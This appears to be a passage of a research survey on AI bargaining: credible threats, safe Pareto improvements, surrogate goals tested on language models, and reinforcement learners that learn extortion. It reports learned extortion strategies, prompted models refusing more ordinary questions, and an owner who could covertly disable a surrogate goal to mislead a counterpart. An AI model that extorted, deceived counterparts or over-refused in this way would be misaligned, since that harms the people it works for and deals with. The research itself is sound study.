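Another objection is that the ROSE value ignores costs already paid. A baker who has made a loaf can give it to a customer or throw it away. He gains nothing by throwing it away, so under the ROSE value she pays him one cent, and he can't make a living that way. The reply is that the two should bargain before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he will bake only for more than that, so a customer who wants the bread commits to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want it, she can commit to paying $2.02 on the days she does.

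The reply works only if she keeps her word once the bread is in the oven. The price also depends on which moves the model includes. If the baker can name a price and throw the loaf away unless she pays it, he too can extract something by going first, and the price of a loaf that she values at $4 comes to $2. Withholding the loaf is then a conditional threat like the flood, though most people would call it an ordinary sale. The ROSE value does not distinguish between the two, so whoever lists the players' moves has to.

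### How people refuse

People refuse unfair offers more often than the probabilistic rule requires. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes ultimatum games in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30 per cent. Rejecting slightly more than two in seven would have made such offers less profitable than an equal split, assuming the farmers always accepted equal splits. The difference is larger for very low offers. Under the rule, a responder would accept 10 per cent of the sum more than half the time, but Güth and Kocher report that acceptance falls quickly towards zero below 20 per cent. These responders may have been angry or attached to a norm. If they only wanted to discourage unfair offers, they gave up more than they needed to.

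*Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) reviews several experiments on whether people make better offers when a responder can announce a refusal in advance. In one, responders in an ultimatum game could request an amount without being bound to it. Larger requests brought larger offers, but responders who could make requests also rejected more offers. In another, responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers and were more likely to reject low ones. By contrast, in a third experiment, on investments that a partner can exploit, participants carried out only one of the five threats they had the chance to act on, though five cases are too few to support much of a conclusion.

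The three economists' own experiment was much larger, with 294 participants in 16 sessions at Virginia Tech. Each participant kept one role for 20 rounds with changing partners. In one version of the game, the first mover could share or grab. Sharing gave the first mover $7 and the second mover $13. After a grab, the second mover could accept $3 and leave the first mover $17, or punish, in which case both got nothing. Other versions varied the amounts, so that punishing cost the second mover between $1 and $5. In half of the sessions, the second mover could send the first mover a message in their own words, either before the first mover chose or after the first mover had begun to grab but could still back down.

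Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) report in *Credible Threats* that allowing messages raised the rate of sharing from 41 to 58 per cent. More than half of the messages contained a threat to punish. The next table compares threats with all other messages.

| | After a threat | After another message |
|---|---|---|
| First mover shares (message before any move) | 66% | 46% |
| First mover backs down (message after a first grab) | 55% | 34% |
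| Second mover punishes a grab (message before any move) | 43% | 18% |
| Second mover punishes a grab (message after a first grab) | 43% | 23% |

Dufwenberg and colleagues explain the pattern by frustration. A second mover who has made a threat expects the first mover to share. In the version above, the second mover expects $13 but can get at most $3 after a grab. The $10 difference is the second mover's frustration, and in their model, the more frustrated people are, the more they will pay to hurt whoever frustrated them. A threat can therefore be credible without a contract or reputation behind it, because making the threat raises the second mover's expectations.

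The evidence for this last step is weaker than the table suggests. The experimenters randomly assigned who could send messages, but participants chose whether to threaten, and those who did may already have been more inclined to punish. Second movers punished about 30 per cent of grabs whether or not messages were possible. However, they said they planned to punish somewhat more often when they could send messages, which slightly favours the theory.

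First movers also seem to have overestimated the chance of punishment. In the games with a message before any move, they put it at 60 per cent on average, while second movers put their own chance of punishing at 45 per cent. A first mover who cares only about money should share when the chance of punishment it expects is above a threshold, which ranges from 53 to 67 per cent depending on the version of the game. Given what second movers planned to do, grabbing would have paid better on average.

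The threats in this experiment demanded more than a fair share, since sharing always gave the second mover between $11 and $15 of the $20. When messages were possible before any move, 85 per cent of first movers shared if that left them with $9, but only 25 per cent did if it left them with $5. They may have resisted the more lopsided demand because it was unfair, or because punishing cost the second mover $5 in that version instead of $1, which made the threat harder to believe. The experiment changed the split and the cost of punishing together, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

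## Making failed bargaining less harmful

Some negotiations between A and B will fail, however carefully they choose their demands. Another group of proposals tries to reduce the harm from these failures without changing the demands or refusals.

### Better off whatever the original plan

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. An agreement to split the hours equally would be a Pareto improvement if both agents otherwise expected less than 50. But if A is confident that B will let it have 60, A has no reason to sign.

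A safe Pareto improvement avoids this difficulty because it improves the result whatever the agents would have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers owners who let representatives play a game for them and cannot predict how the representatives will play. By default, each owner tells its representative to do as well as it can. Different instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if every owner is certain to do at least as well under them as under the default.

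In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission. If both countries send an army to claim the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. Each parliament then tells its commission that any claim must be made by sending the country's leader instead of an army, and that rival claims by the two leaders should count as −3, the same as a war. The game the commissions face has the same structure as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, the two leaders now make rival claims instead, and each country actually gets 1. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, because an unarmed country would otherwise risk invasion.

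Neither parliament has to estimate how likely war was. A commission that would have yielded to an army yields to a leader, so the scheme does not change who gets what when the commissions avoid a clash. The parliaments therefore do not have to agree on who deserves the desert. The scheme does assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is hard to meet in practice, because a commission must treat a harmless clash as if it were a war.

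In the GPU case, suppose the owners arrange for each agent to get 35 hours instead of 20 when their demands for 60 hours collide in the secret game. If the agents behave as before, each can expect 48.3 hours instead of 46.7. But a collision is now less harmful, so if both agents recalculate, each binds itself two times in three instead of one in three. Their demands then collide in four cases out of nine, and each agent can expect only 43.3 hours. The arrangement therefore helps only if the agents bargain as though a collision still left them with 20 hours each.

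### Surrogate goals

An owner can change what an agent cares about so that a failed negotiation does no harm but the agent remains as averse to it as before. Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) illustrates surrogate goals with an example of two business rivals. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob's AI agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and his business suffers. So Bob gives his agent the additional goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money, and makes it care about this as much as about preventing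 the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out this threat would cost her the same, and the agent is just as likely to give in. If the agent refuses, Alice burns the $100 but Bob loses nothing.

The surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off, whereas she would lose her leverage if Bob's agent committed to ignoring all threats. Bob also doesn't have to judge how likely she is to threaten him, as he would if he were paying her to leave him alone. However, if the agent cares equally about the original threat and the surrogate, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate. If burning $99 has the same effect on the agent as $100 of advertising, Alice saves a dollar by choosing the harmless threat. Bob could instead make his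 agent less willing to give in to the original threat. But if Alice then overlooked the surrogate goal, the agent would give in to her less often, and she might run the advertisements more often.

In the GPU case, B's owner could make B as averse to A leaving 10 of A's own hours unused as it is to a flood. A loses the same amount either way. Suppose B again gives in to a demand for 55 hours eight times out of nine. Its owner then averages 42.2 hours if A responds to a refusal by leaving hours unused, compared with 40 if A responds with a flood. The gain is small because B rarely refuses, and a surrogate goal doesn't recover the hours B gives up when it complies.

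### Simulated conflict and renegotiation

Agents can also keep their goals and agree on what will happen if talks fail. In a simulated conflict, they bargain as they otherwise would, but if talks break down, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, mention a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting a disputed territory as it would have had by going to war. Both sides avoid the damage of fighting, but they have to agree on those chances, which may be difficult if each expects to win.

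A renegotiation program is a more general version, which uses the kind of bargaining program that can read its counterpart. It works in four steps:

1. The program contains a default, which is whatever program the agent would otherwise have used.
2. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
3. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
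4. If that result is wasteful, each program names an outcome that is better for both. If they name the same one, they carry it out. Otherwise the default result stands.

Suppose A's default is to demand 80 hours and flood the queue if B refuses, while B's default is to demand 50 whatever A does. Under these defaults, A floods the queue and gets 10 hours, while B gets none. If both programs instead propose letting the scheduler decide, each agent gets 20 hours without having lowered its demand. In DiGiovanni's example, which has the same form but higher stakes, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor, and one of them would otherwise set off a doomsday device.

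### Why an agent might decline

Agents may still refuse to join a scheme that would benefit them all. A might worry that B will bargain harder once it knows that a breakdown will do less damage. B could do this whether or not it joined.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under one main assumption, an agent never expects to lose by adding renegotiation to its default program. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the new program behaves just like the default. If the other does, the two programs either find an improvement or keep the default result. The proof does not require the agents to predict each other correctly. The main assumption is that each agent is certain that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. In particular, a program that doesn't renegotiate must respond to the agent's new program exactly as it would have responded to the agent's default.

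DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that B would single out a program that treats B no differently. But B may not examine A's program that closely. DiGiovanni notes in the agenda that an agent may base its demands on coarser facts, such as whether the other side uses these schemes at all, because it fears that reacting to finer details would make it exploitable. An agent that doesn't use the schemes might then bargain harder against every agent that does.

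A also has to verify what B's program would have done in other circumstances. If B demands 60 hours and claims it would have demanded 60 anyway, A needs to know how B's program would have responded had A stayed out. In the mathematical model A can check this exactly, but few real agents are transparent enough. Surrogate goals might require less, since A would only have to verify that B's owner has changed B's goals and left the bargaining entirely to B. DiGiovanni lists this as an open question. The 2025 paper *Promises Made, Promises Kept* describes a related approach that relies on commitments others can check afterwards.

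The proofs also assume that the agents choose their programs independently. An agent that moves first might influence the other's choice by announcing its own. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the central argument still holds in that case, but says it needs more careful checking.

Oesterheld has raised a different problem, which he calls a gap in the justification. Showing that a scheme is better than the default does not show that it is better than the owner's other options. For example, Bob's surrogate goal may be better for him than telling his agent to bargain normally, but worse than telling it to ignore threats. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly address this by defining an improvement relative to any original program, not just a single default.

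### Inflated demands

These schemes may be safe relative to the agents' original demands, but agents who know that a scheme is coming may choose different demands. In discussing this problem, DiGiovanni cites the researcher Vojtěch Kovařík's objection that the schemes' framing is unrealistic. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who plans to let an AI system manage his resources in 20 years. Because he knows that the system will have surrogate goals, he makes many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train it. The problem is similar to what economists call moral hazard in insurance, where people take more risks because someone else will bear the loss.

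One reply is to require *participation independence*, meaning that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the scheme. B then cannot worsen its bargaining position by joining. In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, this condition holds automatically because the agents choose their programs independently and renegotiation leaves their demands unchanged.

A stricter condition is *foreknowledge independence*, under which the agent demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the other side would stay out. Suppose A demands 60 hours whether or not B joins, but would have demanded only 50 had it known that B would stay out. A meets the first condition but not the second, because its expectation that B might join raised its demand. If B stays out, the two are more likely to end up in a costly conflict than if nobody had thought of the scheme.

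Researchers have not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary. If it is, it matters a good deal whether the demands are set before or after the agent adopts a surrogate goal. An agent that already has the goal when it sets its demands has a reason to be cautious, because it wants to prevent surrogate threats from being carried out. An owner who sets the demands first lacks this reason, because he knows that such threats will not harm him.

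Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe a scheme in which the agents lose as much from a collision as before, but sell an outsider the right to what would have been wasted. In the secret game, A and B could agree that if both demand 60 hours, each will still get only 20, but the 60 hours that the scheduler would have wasted will go to a third agent, C. If C puts the chance of a collision at one in nine, the right to those hours is worth 6.7 hours to C. If C pays that much in advance and A and B split it equally, each can expect 46.7 + 3.3 = 50 hours, as much as if neither could bind itself.

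A and B have no new reason to demand more, provided they sell the right before making any other commitments, C cannot influence what they do, and they do not learn the price until they have chosen their demands. Otherwise, they could infer from the price how likely C thinks a collision is. C makes an ordinary bet and can lose. The scheme also needs someone outside the dispute who can use the hours, which seems easier to arrange on a shared cluster than in a war.

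### Choosing between schemes

A and B may agree that a breakdown should do less harm but disagree about what outcome should replace the current one. If the scheduler would give them 20 hours each after a breakdown, A might propose a 60–40 split instead, and B a 50–50 split. Both agents would do better under either proposal, but they would have to bargain over which to adopt. Without agreeing on what is fair, they can therefore judge a single scheme more easily than they can choose among several.

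DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. In their example, two AI assistants must agree on a time for their owners to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both owners get nothing. Each owner gets at least 1 in any outcome that cannot be improved for one without hurting the other. This pair of minimum values, 1 for each owner, is called the Pareto meet minimum.

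Each program now names a set of acceptable fallbacks instead of a single one, and the set may depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. An assistant can safely include fallbacks that give the other owner no more than 1, since that owner could get as much by conceding and so has little reason to hold out for it. If both assistants include such fallbacks, each owner gets at least 1. This again assumes that neither assistant expects to be punished for including them.

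The guarantee protects mainly against outcomes that are worse for both sides than giving in completely. Suppose the cluster allows only divisions in which each agent gets at least 20 hours. The minimum is then 20 hours each, so the guarantee would replace a flood with the scheduler's division but would not save the 60 hours that the scheduler wastes. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the agents may have no incentive to go beyond the minimum.

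Even this result needs repair, because the program in the proof offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves a counterpart with little to lose by bargaining harder. *Update for readers*, the opening note to a plain-language account of the paper, credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that the offer is unconditional. The proposed repair is to offer the fallback only to a counterpart that does not bargain harder in response, but the note expresses limited confidence that this will work. A July 2026 revision of the account also weakened its claims about how plausible the assumptions are.

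Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player to test how often various schemes are available. Letting the players pay each other made improvements larger and much more common. It also tended to make choosing between those improvements harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other. Schemes that change what the representatives care about, as surrogate goals do, tended to leave easier choices. The payoffs were random numbers, so the results are weak evidence of how often such schemes would be available in real disputes.

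### A test with language models

The theory assumes that an owner can give an agent exactly the surrogate goal the owner wants. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether this is possible with language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

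They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training on examples teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three steps.** The model first decides whether a text contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one in a separate conversation, and then responds to the rewritten version in a third.
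- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This works in the same way, but a model fine-tuned for the task rewrites the threat.

Because the conversations are separate, the model makes its decision without the information that the original threat was harmless. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now well out of date. Only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned. Its fine-tuning, in April 2024, used 69 scenarios for the second method and 71 for the translator, and the rest were kept for testing.

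A few models seemed never to give in to any threat, which would have made success trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The experimenters therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore pointless ones. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often a model with the surrogate goal gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the original model gave in to the ordinary threat. They measured error as the average squared difference between the two probabilities, so an error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

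The third row of the table shows approximate changes in the probability of acting to save money from burning, measured on 1,216 further scenarios with no surrogate threat.

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Much the worst | Best | Close second |
| Change in response to ordinary threats | Substantial | None detected | None detected |
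| Change when money may burn without a threat | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | About 9 points | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests | Lower for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The third row matters because an agent that cares about burning money might waste its owner's resources preventing it. The three-step method largely avoids this, since it leaves the model's instructions unchanged unless it detects a surrogate threat. With prompting alone, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on the general tests, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Prompting also made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had at most a very small effect on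 which statements the models agreed with.

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method, with or without the trained translator, because it combines a close match with the fewest side effects. It did not work for GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. The scenarios were also simple, since each had an obvious surrogate for the original threat and the model could only give in or refuse. If Bob's agent could answer hostile advertising with a campaign of its own, the matching response to burning money would be unclear.

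The experiment did not include a threatener. It shows that some methods can make a model respond to a described threat in roughly the intended way, but not that a threatener would choose the harmless threat, or that agents with surrogate goals would keep their own demands unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

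Above all, Alice would have to believe that the surrogate goal is real. She has reason to doubt it, because Bob would gain most by persuading her to burn money and then letting his agent ignore the threat. With the three-step method, he could do this by switching off the translation. Alice would have to check both the model and the code around it, and know that neither would change before the agent answered her. DiGiovanni suggests that Bob could compensate her for the remaining risk by making his agent respond to a surrogate threat that costs her noticeably less than the original. The discount needed depends on how much she distrusts him, which nobody has yet measured.

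## What reinforcement learners do: extortion, cooperation and fair splits

An agent that only learns to collect more reward may end up making threats or insisting on a fair share, although nobody designed it to. Researchers have studied this mostly in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which repeats the game that Tennenholtz's two programmers played once over their disk space. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

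A player always scores higher within a round by defecting. But it can give the other player a reason to cooperate by making its next move depend on the other's last one. The players exchange no messages, so one can threaten the other only through its pattern of play, which the other has to learn from experience.

### How an extortion strategy works

The best-known pattern is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of strategies that also look back only one round. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, a player who uses one can force a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs. An extortion strategy counts each player's gain over the 1 point for mutual defection and enforces

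own gain = χ × other player's gain.

The extorter chooses χ (the Greek letter chi). At χ = 3, it gains three points for every point that the victim gains.

One player can enforce this alone by adjusting how often it cooperates. After each round, the extorter subtracts three times the victim's gain from its own. It then changes its probability of cooperating in proportion to the result, starting from 1 if it just cooperated and 0 if it just defected. For example, it can cooperate with probability 11/13 after both have cooperated, 1/2 after only it has cooperated, 7/26 after only the victim has, and 0 after both have defected. Over a long game these changes average out to zero, because a player switches from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back. Since the changes are proportional to the result, the result also averages out to zero, which means the extorter's average gain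 is three times the victim's.

Suppose the victim cooperates in every round and the extorter defects in a fraction f of them. The victim then averages 3 − 3f points and the extorter 3 + 2f. After subtracting the 1 point for mutual defection from each, the rule requires

2 + 2f = 3 × (2 − 3f), so f = 4/11.

The extorter averages 3.73 points and the victim 1.91. The table gives the results for other values of χ.

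| χ | Extorter defects in | Extorter's average | Victim's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% of rounds | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 36% | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 56% | 4.13 | 1.31 |

The victim cannot do better than this against an extorter that never changes its strategy. If the victim always defects instead, both players get 1 point. The victim is much like a responder in the ultimatum game who has to choose between a small share and nothing.

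At χ = 1 the two gains are equal, and the same method can produce tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player and an extorter both make the other's payoff rise and fall with their own, differing only in how much they keep. If A and B divided their 60 hours of gains this way, χ = 3 would give the extorter 45 of them, for a 65–35 split overall, while χ = 1 would give 50–50.

Suppose an extorter with χ = 3 meets a player that enforces χ = 1. The first makes its own gain three times the other's, and the second makes the gains equal. Both conditions can hold only if both gains are zero, so each player gets 1 point. The player that insists on equality loses the 0.91 points it could have gained by cooperating, while the extorter loses 2.73. To gain anything, the extorter has to lower its χ to 1. Two extorters with χ = 3 are stuck at 1 point each for the same reason.

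People sometimes comply with extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which people played against computers that used either extortionate or generous strategies. Extortion earned more than generosity when the sessions were long enough and people knew they faced a computer. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about as often with the extortionate computer as with the generous one. Over half of the extortion strategies ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation gives.

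### Learning to influence another learner

A naive learner treats the other player as part of a fixed environment. It therefore learns to cooperate with an extorter whose strategy is fixed, because cooperating gives it a higher payoff than defecting. When two naive learners play each other, both usually end up defecting in every round.

Opponent shaping is a way out of this. The shaper acts to steer what the other agent learns. An early method was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A LOLA agent assumes the other player is about to take an ordinary learning step, calculates how a change in its own policy would alter that step, and adjusts its policy accordingly. When two LOLA agents trained together in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat.

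In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) replaced LOLA's short forecast with trial and error. Their agent, M-FOS, treats each whole game as one move in a longer game that lasts for 100 of its opponent's learning steps. It chooses a policy for each game and learns to maximise its total score over all 100. The next table gives average scores in two games. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. In Chicken, each player scores 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, it loses 1 point and the other gains 1.

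| Players | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Naive / naive | −1.98 / −1.98 | 0 / 0 |
| LOLA / naive | −1.30 / −1.52 | 0.94 / −0.97 |
| LOLA / LOLA | −1.09 / −1.09 | −85.96 / −85.96 |
| M-FOS / naive | −0.51 / −2.14 | 0.97 / −1.03 |
| M-FOS / LOLA | −0.73 / −2.09 | −0.94 / 0.87 |
| M-FOS / M-FOS | −1.01 / −1.01 | −0.01 / −0.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS played tit-for-tat against the naive learner until the learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and defection. The naive learner scored less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting, because its learning steps were too small to keep up with M-FOS's changes in strategy. M-FOS learned something close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy when it faced an opponent that could see its next policy and work out the best reply.

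Whether a learner finds extortion may depend on the optimisation method used to train it. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two methods and, for each pairing, reported the better of the two scores. M-FOS exploited LOLA with one method, as the table shows, but with the other both scored close to −1, about what they would have got from mutual cooperation.

The Chicken results look like the commitment race described earlier. A LOLA agent heads straight after its first update because that update assumes the other player will learn to swerve. This works against a naive learner. When two LOLA agents play each other, each treats the other as a naive learner, and they crash in most rounds. M-FOS gave way to LOLA when it had to start from a random policy. When M-FOS could also choose its first policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5, so the outcome depended on which agent could start shaping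 the other first.

A shaper can gain at the other agent's expense in one game and benefit both agents almost equally in another. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) trained an agent called Shaper, which keeps a memory of earlier games while its opponent learns. In one game, players score by collecting coins and lose points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Shaper averaged 4.63 there and the naive learner −3.35. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating takes several moves, Shaper averaged 22.4 and the naive learner 21.5, compared with roughly 6 or 7 each when neither agent was shaping the other. Khan and colleagues consider the coin game a poor test because simple strategies are enough to shape an opponent in it.

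### Why two extorters may start to cooperate

M-FOS exploited naive learners but cooperated with copies of itself. Its training had gradually shifted from playing naive learners to playing these copies. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why this order helps. It distinguishes naive learners, which update after every batch of games, from learning-aware agents, which keep the same weights over many batches and so see the naive learners change.

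In their analysis of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a learning-aware agent that trains against naive learners comes to extort them, even if it starts out always defecting. If two such extorters then train against each other, both become cooperative. Neither changes its weights during the series of games in which the other is trying to shape it, so each in effect faces an extorter that will not give way. Like the victim in the earlier example, each gains by cooperating more, and both learn to do so and stop extorting.

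Learning-aware agents trained only with one another from the start could not escape mutual defection, because they never saw another agent change in response to their play. When naive learners were also present, always defecting was no longer an equilibrium, and the learning-aware agents ended up cooperating with one another. They had a reason to switch from defecting to extorting because naive learners were in the group, but the presence of other learning-aware agents gave them a reason to stop extorting.

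This also explains when LOLA leads to cooperation. A LOLA agent models its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current policy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled learner still resembles the real opponent, and two LOLA agents learn to cooperate. If it looks many steps ahead, the modeled learner becomes much easier to influence than the real opponent, so both agents try to extort each other and both score badly.

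Meulemans and colleagues also tested larger neural networks in a game about a shared resource. Two players collect apples, which grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river, and either player can temporarily freeze the other. Learning-aware agents got naive ones to clean more and freeze less. The naive agents still earned more than they did against agents trained by rival methods, much as an extorted player gets more than it would from mutual defection. When learning-aware agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly. These results come from five training runs.

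### Adaptation within a single game

These methods still require a designer to decide which agents are naive and which are learning-aware. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) dropped this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. All of their learning agents were small neural networks that took the whole history of the current game as input, so they could adapt during a game even though ordinary reinforcement learning changed their weights only between games.

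Each game was an iterated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 2 for the defector and −1 for the other player. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of opponent it had.

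Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. In the first, a standard method, each agent raises its own expected reward and treats the others as part of the environment. In the second, which they call predictive policy improvement, a network learns to predict actions, observations and rewards, and the agent uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours the actions that seem to lead to more reward. Over 10 training runs, agents of both types learned to cooperate with other learning agents.

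They then removed parts of this arrangement to see which ones mattered:

- **Known opponents.** The agents learned at the start of each game whether they faced another learner. If they faced a fixed strategy, they also received its probabilities.
- **No fixed strategies.** The agents trained only against another learning agent.

In both cases the learning agents ended up defecting against each other. An agent that already knows its opponent's strategy doesn't need to infer it from the opponent's moves, and an agent that never meets varied opponents has little reason to learn how. For predictive policy improvement, the effect of the second change is harder to isolate, because it also removed the agents' initial training on games between fixed strategies. But agents trained with the standard method, which had no such initial training, also ended up defecting.

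Three further experiments tested the proposed explanation one step at a time. In the first, an agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify a new opponent within a game and switch to the best reply. In the second, Weis and colleagues froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. Because the first agent adapted well, the new agent could learn to extort it by playing in a way that made cooperation look like the best reply.

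In the third experiment, two of these extorters trained against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more as the game went on, and changes to their weights between games then reinforced this cooperation. In the full mixed group, each agent both adapted during a game and learned, over many games, to exploit the others' adaptation. Early in training, learning agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later in the game.

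The evidence is stronger for predictive policy improvement than for the standard method. Extorters trained by the standard method moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random starting point. The two methods also produced different kinds of extortion. With predictive policy improvement, the extorter took the larger share but averaged about 0.9, slightly less than steady mutual cooperation yields. With the standard method, it averaged about 1.25, apparently by exploiting its opponent in a more complicated way.

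The fixed length of the games may also matter. If both players know when a repeated prisoner's dilemma will end, backward induction leads them to defect throughout. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable learner might learn to defect near the end, and the experiment does not show what would happen then.

If A and B learned in this way, each agent's readiness to adapt during a negotiation would teach the other to demand more. Each would then learn that the other gives way less than it expected. "Extortion" here describes only who gets the larger share, not whether the pressure is also coercion.

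### Learned refusals and fairer offers

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents choose whether to cooperate but do not negotiate a division. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained one neural network to make offers and another to accept or reject them. They bargained over three issues at once, and each round of delay reduced the value of an agreement by 5 per cent. If they did not agree by the deadline, each received −1.

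At first, the accepting network took whatever it was offered, and the offering network kept most of the value. After about 1,600 rounds of training, the accepting network began to let the talks fail. Both networks' rewards dropped to −1, and the offers then became fairer. Chang calls these refusals non-credible threats, but the offering network learned to expect them, so they were as credible to it as B's trained refusals are to A.

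The evidence for this interpretation is mainly the order of events during training, so the refusals might have begun as an instability in learning and still had the same effect on the offers. In a simpler version, where the only possible offers were 50–50 and 90–10, the responder again held out, and the chance of an equal offer rose as a negotiation went on. Chang compares this with evolutionary simulations of the ultimatum game by Martin Nowak and colleagues. In those simulations, players who made and accepted low offers took over the population unless proposers could see which offers a responder had accepted before, in which case players who made fair offers and insisted on them took over. In both cases, a responder gains from refusing only if it affects later offers.

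*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) builds this kind of reciprocity into the learning rule. Reinforcement learners often use an action's "advantage", which measures how much better the action turned out than the agent could have expected in that situation. An Advantage Alignment agent adds a term to its usual learning signal, in which it multiplies its own past advantages in the game by the other agent's current advantage. If the product is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat its current action.

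If B has done better than expected with A so far, the extra term makes B more likely to take actions that benefit A. If B has done worse, perhaps because A keeps demanding 60 hours, the term makes B more likely to take actions that hurt A, such as refusing. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the policies, LOLA relies on a similar product of advantages. Their own agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma over 10 runs.

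They also used a negotiation game in which two agents divide several types of items. The number of items and their value to each agent change at random from round to round, and agents that fail to agree get nothing. Duque and colleagues report the best results at the time on a version with continuous offers. They made both agents' values public because their method uses an estimate of how well the other agent is doing and would otherwise have an unfair advantage over ordinary learners. The game therefore leaves out one of the main reasons threats fail, which is that A may not know about B's backup of 30 hours.

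### Learning when to commit

The learners described so far influence each other only through repeated play. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* lets agents bind themselves to a joint plan. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit to them. If all the agents commit, the environment carries out the plan; otherwise, they all act freely. Each agent learns what to propose, when to commit, and what to do without an agreement.

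In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Without an agreement, they always defected. They also refused to commit to cooperating with an agent that proposed to defect, so a stubborn defector could not exploit them. They still learned to accept plans in which they defected and the other agent cooperated, which shows that they protected themselves but did not insist on fairness.

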